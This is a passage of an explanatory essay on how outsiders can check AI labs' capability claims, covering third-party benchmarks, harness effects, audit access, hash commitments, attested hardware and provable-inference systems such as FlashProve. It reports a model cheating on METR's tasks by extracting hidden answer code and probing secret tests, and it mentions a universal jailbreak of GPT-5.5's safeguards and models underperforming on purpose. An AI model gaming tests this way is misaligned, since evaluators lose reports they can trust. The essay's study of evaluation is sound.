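Checking code is therefore only as reliable as the tests used. A program that searches for high scores tends to find mistakes in the test that assigns them, and Sakana's test was an ordinary piece of research software that few people had examined. AI systems that produce millions of attempted proof steps could find mistakes in Lean's kernel too, but the kernel is small, many people have studied it, and a suspicious reader can recheck the proof with a different kernel.

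## What does a test by outsiders establish?

Judging whether a model is good at mathematics takes a test with many questions, whereas a single Lean file can settle whether a theorem is true. People have more reason to believe the test score if the developer did not produce it. In a third-party evaluation, people outside the company design or run the test, as the archivists did when they tried Harrow's model on unpublished registers. The International Mathematical Olympiad did part of this in 2025, when it set and marked the paper while Google DeepMind ran the model.

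A good outside test can support all five parts of a capability claim, which neither a demonstration nor a proof can do, but only under certain conditions. If the developer has seen the questions, the model may be reproducing answers it was given beforehand. If the testers get a different model from the one in the claim, their score doesn't apply to the claimed model. Too little time or computing power, or a poorly built harness, can make a strong model look weak. And if the company can block publication, the public may hear only about the tests that went well.

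### Questions the developer has not seen

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The research group Epoch AI built the benchmark and kept nearly all the problems unpublished, which should have stopped any model from learning them in training.

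On the day of the announcement, Epoch AI posted a new version of its FrontierMath paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions to most of them. It said a contract had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier. OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI, so nobody had yet checked o3's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

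Having the answers can distort a score even if the developer keeps such a promise, because the developer can use them to mark several versions of a model, with several harnesses, and announce whichever does best.

Epoch AI ran its own test of o3 when OpenAI released it in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. With 290 problems, chance accounts for only about 3.5 percentage points either way. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have got its 25% by using a better harness, more computing power or an older set of 180 problems. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, but the 25% drew more attention.

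The drop is weak evidence that o3 had memorised the answers. OpenAI also owned most of the problems in Epoch AI's retest, so a model that had memorised them should have done well again in April.

### The model that people can use

OpenAI also had ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI puzzles, test o3 in December. Each puzzle in the first series gives a few examples of one pattern of coloured squares changing into another, and the solver has to infer the rule. On 100 unpublished puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's usual spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

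When o3 went on sale, ARC Prize tested it again. The model scored 41% on the low reasoning setting and 53% on the medium one. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one in December, that every version on sale used less computing, and that it had trained the December model, but not the new one, on ARC Prize's public practice puzzles.

Both tests were sound, but they measured different systems. The December test was good evidence that OpenAI had a system that could score 87.5%, so a bet that such a system existed should have paid out. But it was poor evidence about the o3 that customers could buy four months later.

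Meta's handling of Llama 4 was less innocent. Meta released it on 5 April 2025 and advertised that one of the models, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a site where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings. Meta did mention in its announcement that it had entered an "experimental chat version", but it released a different version for download. The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers with a lot of emojis. When LMArena tested the released version, it came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters.

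Selection may also have raised the rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of LMArena, counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately on the site before the launch. If 27 equally good models each receive a rating with some random error, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors too high. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of the winner's lead would have been real, but a reader who saw only the winning rating could not tell how much.

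### A suitable harness

ARC Prize's third series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June 2026, scored only 7.8%.

OpenAI attributed its model's low score to ARC Prize's test harness, the software that ran the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI switched on two features that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one, called compaction, that summarises a long history instead of cutting it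 off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this finding, but ARC Prize's own tests of a later OpenAI model bear it out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on unpublished games with both kinds of harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
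| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. Its score depended heavily on reasoning effort in that setup, but hardly at all with the memory features. Much of the extra reasoning under the standard harness may have gone into reconstructing what the model had already worked out. The best run with the memory features was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

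ARC Prize now publishes both numbers, for good reasons. A single minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to work with it. The other harness measures how well the model does with the features its developer designed for it. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do in practice, since OpenAI's customers get those features. But both numbers depend on the harness as well as the model, so a claim that omits the harness is incomplete.

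ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. Astra built small programs for each game, including a maze solver. The people in ARC Prize's comparison group had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

Developers' own figures can also change. OpenAI revised five of its published metrics for Astra after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

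### When the model cheats

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, expresses its results as a time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has the model attempt the same tasks. The model's chance of success usually falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success declines, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

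In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a usable number. OpenAI had given METR fairly generous access: the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its Codex harness. The number was unusable because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests METR would use to mark it.

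METR normally counts cheating as failure, and by that rule it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but so few long tasks remained that the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement.

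Counting a cheated task as a failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. A stricter test environment would help, though METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it. So the outside test's most important conclusion rested partly on the company's own numbers. The only other independent results at launch came from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. SecureBio found that a version without guardrails scored 68.3% on a test of advanced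 bioengineering knowledge, up from 59.7% for GPT-5.5.

### Running out of hard tasks

Even with honest models, METR was running short of tasks hard enough for them to fail. Most of the tasks used to estimate its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If a model completes nearly all of them, the data can't distinguish a horizon just beyond the longest task from one many times longer. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

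METR added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would take about seven months to catch up with a set of tasks four times as long as those they can manage now. Building such a set is slow because it means paying skilled people to spend days on each task to find out how long it takes.

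A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace someone for 27 hours, since by definition it fails half of the tasks of that length. METR also reports horizons at 80% success, but not at 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It also says that the tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that AI agents do substantially worse when their work is marked as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

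The November report therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

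Tests like these are harder to exhaust, but their scores depend on who marks them, a problem that automatic marking had removed. Someone who thinks METR's staff have narrow tastes in evaluations can dismiss the result for that reason, which they couldn't do with a failed software test.

ARC-AGI-3 has already stopped distinguishing between the leading models. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 97%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%, so a better model could not score higher.

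### A test that stopped at the safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it to the public in April 2026. The institute rated it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, though it seemed slightly weaker overall than Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos.

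OpenAI's case for releasing the model depended on a second claim, that its safeguards would stop ordinary users from getting this kind of help. The institute tested the safeguards too, and in six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers working for it had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version.

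The newsletter's claim that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release is slightly overstated, because OpenAI also cited outside testers. But OpenAI had hired those testers and reported their findings itself. The institute's report is strong evidence of what GPT-5.5 can do, but almost none of what the final safeguards prevent.

The distinction also matters for forecasting questions that require public access. If a model can break into networks but refuses to do so for ordinary customers, the public has access to the model but not to that ability. Few of these questions specify whether the public must have access to the ability or only to the model.

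### Freedom to publish

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says it understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and that the review didn't lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

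In November 2026 METR published a much deeper investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR saw Anthropic's internal test scores, computing budgets and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

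Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which of METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

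The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence would make its case stronger. That may be so, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't settle the question because they have only METR's judgement, which deserves considerable weight, and the published evidence, which may support that judgement less firmly than the full evidence does.

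The right to disclose redactions is still valuable, because it lets the evaluator tell readers that something is missing, so they know where to be careful. Without it, a company could suppress a finding silently, and anyone reading a favourable report would have to wonder how many unfavourable ones never appeared.

### How much access?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels to fill the gap:

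| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probability the model gave each word | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
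| AL3 | White-box: see all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when the release decision depends on the test |

Deeper access mainly helps evaluators find abilities that ordinary questions miss. A model may refuse a task it could do, or perform below its true level. Reading its reasoning can help distinguish refusal from inability, and further training may bring out an ability that prompting did not. Seeing the probabilities the model assigns to words also makes scores less noisy.

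These levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the worry is that testers will wrongly conclude a model lacks one. Milestones are usually easier to establish, because AL1 is enough when a model solves fresh problems in front of the testers. Being confident that a model cannot do something takes something like AL3. A forecaster who wants to know when an ability first appeared needs that kind of evidence about earlier models.

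The time outside testers get with a model varies as much as their access to it. Charnock and colleagues report that it ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days, and that the UK institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A few days may be enough to run a prepared test, but they leave little time to find out why a model failed or to repair a broken task.

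*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident the public can be in a finding. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Only at AAL-4 could they rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

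By this standard, no outside test today can rule out a determined fraud. But most of the failures described above involved no fraud, so this is less alarming for milestones than it may sound. The company had funded the benchmark, changed the model or chosen the harness, and a reader who knew this could allow for it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend rules that would have exposed several of these problems early. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and a finding would lapse automatically once the system had changed enough to undermine it. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, so they stand to gain from more auditing, but the proposals seem reasonable.

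### Why companies hold back

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. An evaluator who learns how to get around a model's safeguards could leak the method. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising an in-depth test takes time from staff who are also trying to launch a product, and a long test can delay the launch.

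Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries handle the same problems. Evaluators can study a model's internals through an interface that prevents them from copying it. They can read documents in a supervised room, using temporary accounts that log their activity, and one staff member can manage the contact. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with security firms hired to break into their systems.

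These replies are more convincing about security than about speed. Charnock and colleagues concede that some of the technical tools are still too slow or awkward for large models, and no interface makes up for a month of delay. A company could reduce the delay by letting evaluators start before it has finished its own tests, but the model may then change during the evaluation, as GPT-5.5's safeguards did. Putting evaluators inside the company would help with this. In December 2026, thezvi noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI had announced it would allow some form of this.

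The companies' safety frameworks promise much less than independent replication. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides that a launch warrants it and suitable testing is available. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to seek outside experts' input on its assessments, and since February 2026 it has required outside review of the company's risk reports in some circumstances. Such a reviewer judges whether the company's reasoning is sound but does not necessarily rerun the tests. The EU code goes further and calls for signatories to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to those already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

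None of these documents gives outsiders a general right to repeat a company's headline test and publish a different result. Epoch AI and ARC Prize could do that for o3 in April 2025 because OpenAI was already selling access to the model, but they would have needed an invitation to test an internal one.

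## Can a lab prove a claim and keep the model or method secret?

A company that keeps a model internal can use four techniques to prove something about the model or its results to outsiders while hiding the rest. From weakest to strongest, they are commitments, challenges set by outsiders, tests on secure hardware, and cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an output.

### Commitments

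A commitment is a published code that lets others check, once a hidden document or model is revealed, that it hasn't changed since the code was published. The code usually comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces a string of 64 characters, which begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody has published a practical way to work back from a SHA-256 string to the file, or to find two files with the same string.

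Suppose Harrow, the imaginary company from earlier sections, wants to be able to prove in September what it knew on 20 May:

1. It writes a document D that describes the model's results on Ottoman registers.
2. It picks a long random number r.
3. On 20 May it publishes the hash of the two together, c = H(r, D), somewhere that it can't later alter, such as a newspaper.
4. On 9 September it publishes D and r. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the newspaper.

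Without the random number, a rival who suspected what Harrow had found could hash a few thousand likely sentences and see whether one matched.

A match proves that Harrow had written the document by 20 May. This is useful because outsiders otherwise have only a developer's own records of when it discovered something. But a match doesn't prove that the document is true, because Harrow could have hashed a false document in the same way.

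Astronomers used anagrams for the same purpose. In the summer of 1610 Galileo saw that Saturn had an odd shape, and he sent out a scrambled string of 37 letters. In November he gave the solution, a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". The anagram protected his priority, but he was wrong about Saturn, because the two companions he thought he had seen were its rings. The commitment was also weak, since the same letters can spell more than one sentence. Johannes Kepler rearranged all 37 into a clumsy line about two moons of Mars, which astronomers did find in 1877. A dishonest sender could therefore wait to see which solution proved correct and claim to have meant that one.

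Hashing prevents that trick, but someone can still make many commitments and open only the one that turns out to be right. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone who commits to every set can later open the correct one. Harrow could similarly publish a hash every month, each hiding a claim it hoped would come true. Outsiders therefore need to know how many commitments a company has made. The company can help by numbering them in one public list and promising to open them all by a fixed date.

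A company can also commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights file. If Meta had done this with the version of Llama 4 Maverick that it entered on LMArena, anyone who downloaded the released version could have seen that the files differed. This check doesn't work for a model that stays on the company's servers, because outsiders have no file to hash.

### Challenge and response

A lab can show that it has a secret method by using it to solve problems that outsiders set. Mathematicians did this in public contests in sixteenth-century Italy, where a reputation for solving hard problems could win them a teaching post.

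Scipione del Ferro of Bologna found how to solve equations of the form x³ + px = q, with p and q positive. He kept the method secret but taught it to his student Antonio Maria Fior. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher, and each man set the other 30 problems. All of Fior's problems required del Ferro's method. Tartaglia worked out the method independently shortly before the deadline and solved all 30 within a couple of hours, while Fior made little progress on Tartaglia's more varied problems.

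In modern notation, the method is:

x = ∛(√(q²/4 + p³/27) + q/2) − ∛(√(q²/4 + p³/27) − q/2)

Tartaglia's formula gives x = 2 for x³ + 6x = 20. Anyone can check that 8 + 12 = 20 without seeing the formula, so he could prove his ability and keep the method secret. This equation would be a poor challenge, though, because trying 1 and then 2 also finds the answer. A good challenge is easy to check and practically impossible to answer without the method. Setting many problems also helps, because someone with a 50% chance of bluffing through each one would get through 30 independent problems about once in a billion contests (0.5³⁰).

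Outsiders have to choose the test problems. Otherwise, a lab that claimed it could factor enormous numbers could multiply two primes it already knew and pretend to have found them by factoring the product.

Claims to have broken a code suit this technique well. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, discusses an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. A full attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and check whether it recovers secret keys and signs messages they choose. To hide the method, the lab could keep the code private and return only the forged signatures. Attacks that only speed up code-breaking are harder to verify, because they may still take far too long for anyone to run.

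A successful response is good evidence that the ability is real and repeatable, and that the answers aren't copied, because the problems are new. It is poor evidence of which system produced the answers. Harrow could give the archivists' pages to a retired palaeographer and return the transcriptions as the model's work. A time limit helps rule this out, because no palaeographer can transcribe a thousand pages in ten minutes.

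The technique also reveals that a method exists. Tartaglia said he started working on the equations after hearing that Fior had learned the secret from a great master. A rumour similarly prompted OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

### A hidden test on a hidden model

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. Anthropic has worked on a version called confidential inference, in which servers have to prove themselves trustworthy before anyone's data becomes readable on them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using such environments so that countries can test each other's models. Harrow and the archivists could do it like this:

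1. They agree on a test program, including the time limit and the number of attempts.
2. The chip loads the program, hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called attestation, and it lets both sides check that a genuine chip is running the program they approved.
3. Harrow sends the model and the archivists send their pages, both encrypted so that only the sealed program can read them.
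4. The program hashes the model, runs the test, and releases a signed report containing only the hash and the score.

Harrow never sees the questions, and the archivists never see the model. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information (log₂ 101), so it reveals almost nothing about the model's billions of weights. The hash ties the score to one model, so Harrow can't later credit it to another. If the sealed program has no connection to the outside, nobody can help the model during the test. That makes attested testing the best of the four techniques for establishing the conditions behind a claim. Its main limitation is that a program has to mark the answers, which works for transcriptions with an answer key but not for essays.

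All this depends on the hardware. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation only moves trust to the chip maker's keys and software, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Song adds that attestation works only on particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model itself.

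A company seeking credit for a milestone is a less formidable opponent than a state, but it would usually own the machines and so have plenty of opportunity to tamper with them. Running the test in a neutral data centre would be better. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger remedy, which is to enclose each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip does. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign reports.

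Petrie and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to make tests robust against a model trained to underperform, though a lab that wants to prove its model has an ability has no reason to train it that way.

### How FlashProve works

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). The team tested it on the same 400-billion-parameter model, Llama 4 Maverick, using a compressed version of the public weights.

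1. **Convert the model to whole numbers.** The usual arithmetic of language models involves rounding that can vary from run to run, and a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer.
2. **Commit to the weights.** This takes about 39 minutes. Each customer downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment, which serves for roughly 16 million requests before the provider has to make a new one.
3. **Answer the request and prove the calculation.** The proving program goes through the model in segments. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100, a data-centre graphics chip, gets through about 110 tokens per second.
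4. **Check the proof.** The customer needs the commitment, the request, the reply and the proof, which is about 19 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens. Checking takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, without a graphics chip or the weights.

Someone can check a huge calculation without redoing it by turning its rules into an equation between two polynomials and testing that equation at a random point. If every step is right, the two sides are the same polynomial and agree everywhere. Even one wrong step makes them different polynomials, which can agree at no more than d points if they have degree d. FlashProve uses a number system with about 2⁶⁴ elements. If d were about a billion (2³⁰), a false equation would pass with probability at most 2³⁰/2⁶⁴, or about one in 17 billion, and checking more points would lower that probability.

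If the provider knew in advance which points would be checked, it could prepare a false record that passes at those points. It therefore commits to its record of the calculation first, and a hash of that commitment determines the points. Random masking hides the weights. This kind of proof is called a zkSNARK. It is short, quick to check and reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

According to Help Net Security, generating the proofs took about 72 times as much graphics-chip time across all runs as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, needed to process the same text. At the heaviest load, it took 94 times as much. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's speed, that would take about nine seconds.

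Even a 70-fold overhead is too high for everyday chat, but a lab might accept it for a milestone. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. At 110 tokens per second, proving them all would take one H100 about 37 years, or 10,000 of them about a day and a half. The actual time would probably be much longer, because OpenAI's model is presumably larger than Maverick. FlashProve also can't yet handle a context of more than 1,024 tokens, and an agent working on a hard theorem needs far more.

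### The mismatch with ordinary inference

FlashProve proves what the whole-number version of a model would answer, which is often not what customers get. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer adds 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even when set to always pick the most likely next token.

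Small differences in arithmetic sometimes change the chosen token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, reports that FlashProve's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If disagreements were independent, a 50-token reply would have only about a 3% chance of matching throughout at the 6.8% rate (0.932⁵⁰). In Anthropic's own test, none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position (Ticong, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*). An honest provider serving the ordinary model would therefore often fail an exact check.

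FlashProve has a looser setting that accepts some departures from the model's top choice. This setting can check every token of a reply, whereas the default checks just one. But passing the looser check doesn't prove how the text was produced, and someone has to judge whether the permitted departures are small enough. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use to vary their answers.

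Two other systems from November make different compromises. One, Solberg's Sable, proves the whole reply, including random sampling and where the reply stops, for contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are larger and leak information about the weights. About 20,000 proofs leak enough to expose a private model, so Sable suits open models better than secret ones.

Song's FlashProve-Next lets the provider run its ordinary model, then checks a random sample of the work. If half the work is bad, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a cheat with 2⁶⁴ attempts would almost certainly fail. But by default, the system tolerates bad work that makes up less than half of the total. It would catch a provider that switched to a cheaper model for a whole reply, but might miss one that replaced a few decisive lines of a proof.

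FlashProve's software could also contain mistakes. The team used Lean to prove that its protocol is sound, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The fast checking program has no formal guarantee, though it agreed with a slower one written in Lean on every test proof. Infobae adds that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the model's weights.

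### Which model answered, and who helped it

Even a perfect version of FlashProve would establish only that a committed model gave a certain output for a certain input. If a mathematician pasted their own proof into the prompt and asked the model to repeat it, FlashProve could truthfully certify that the model produced the proof.

If the full prompt is public, readers can see any help it contains, but people could have helped in other ways. They may have tried 500 prompts and published the best answer, or trained the model on a colleague's unpublished solution. An agent also receives search results, output from other programs and messages from other agents, any of which a person could have written. Proving that nobody helped would require a record of the whole run, starting from a prompt that contained only the problem, with a reliable account of where every later input came from. Attested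 hardware is better suited to this because it can isolate the whole system throughout the run.

Customers also need to know which model the commitment belongs to. According to Ticong, they have to get the model's identifier from a trusted source other than the service they are checking. Otherwise, a company could commit to a cheap model, give it the name of an expensive one and still supply valid proofs. For an internal model, an outside evaluator could test the committed version and publish its identifier with the scores. Later proofs would then show that the tested model had produced a result.

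### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced a result but were largely unwilling to show it. In a joint statement on OpenAI's website, they said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that keep internet communications secure. According to the companies, these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST selected to withstand future quantum computers.

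The companies did not name any algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

The statement provides little evidence of the models' capabilities. It does not identify the models or give the cost, the number of attempts or the amount of human help. It makes clear that researchers found the weaknesses while testing the models, but not that the models found them. But the companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, which suggests that the models contributed substantially.

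Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed part of the claim after a briefing from the US. It said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It too saw no immediate threat. The centre has the expertise to judge such a claim because it belongs to GCHQ, the intelligence agency that kept its own invention of public-key cryptography secret for over two decades. But the public doesn't know whether the centre's experts examined the mathematics themselves or relied on the Americans' account.

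*OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the US National Security Agency had already warned that recent discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The companies are also spending their own money to move their systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Both the warning and the spending suggest that the weaknesses are real.

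The public can therefore be fairly confident that there are new weaknesses in algorithms in use today. The weaknesses are probably in public-key cryptography, which computers use to agree on secret keys and sign messages, because that is what the post-quantum standards replace. It is much less clear how serious they are. "Weakness" could mean anything from a method that recovers keys in an afternoon to one that speeds up an attack but leaves it impractical. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

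Each of the four techniques could have given the public more:

| Technique | What the companies could have done | What the public would have gained | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Published a hash of each company's full report | Later proof of what each company knew by 5 December | Almost none |
| Challenge and response | Broken fresh keys made by independent cryptographers | Evidence that the attack works, and how quickly | The cryptographers would learn which algorithm is weak |
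| Secure hardware | Had a sealed model look for the attack again, starting from public information | Evidence that the model can find it without help | A long, expensive run, with a dangerous output to protect |
| Cryptographic proof | Proved that they could break at least one of several kinds of key, without showing which | Evidence that anyone could check | A shorter list of suspects for attackers |

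A zero-knowledge proof can show that companies have broken at least one of several algorithms without revealing which. Independent cryptographers would make one fresh public key for each of, say, ten algorithms and destroy the matching private keys. The companies would break whichever they could, then prove that they knew at least one of the ten private keys, without revealing the key or its position in the list. This would work only if the attack were fast enough to run. If it sped up a calculation that remained impractical, the companies could not recover a key, and specialists would have to examine the argument for the attack.

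There are good reasons to withhold almost all of this for now. An attacker who knew which algorithm was weak would know where to look, and might have capable AI models to help. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and doing so does not protect messages already intercepted and stored. Knowing which algorithms are affected would help defenders fix the most exposed systems first, but most can start without knowing, because the companies and the US government recommend moving to the post-quantum standards either way.

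Anthropic was much more open when the danger was smaller. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and described its attacks on HAWK and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk.

These reasons do not apply to a commitment. Attackers could have learned nothing from a properly randomised hash of the reports. When the companies eventually publish their methods, outsiders could have used the hash to check that the reports existed on 5 December and had not been changed since. The joint statement contains no such hash. The companies could still publish one, but it would only let outsiders check that the reports had not changed since the day the hash appeared.

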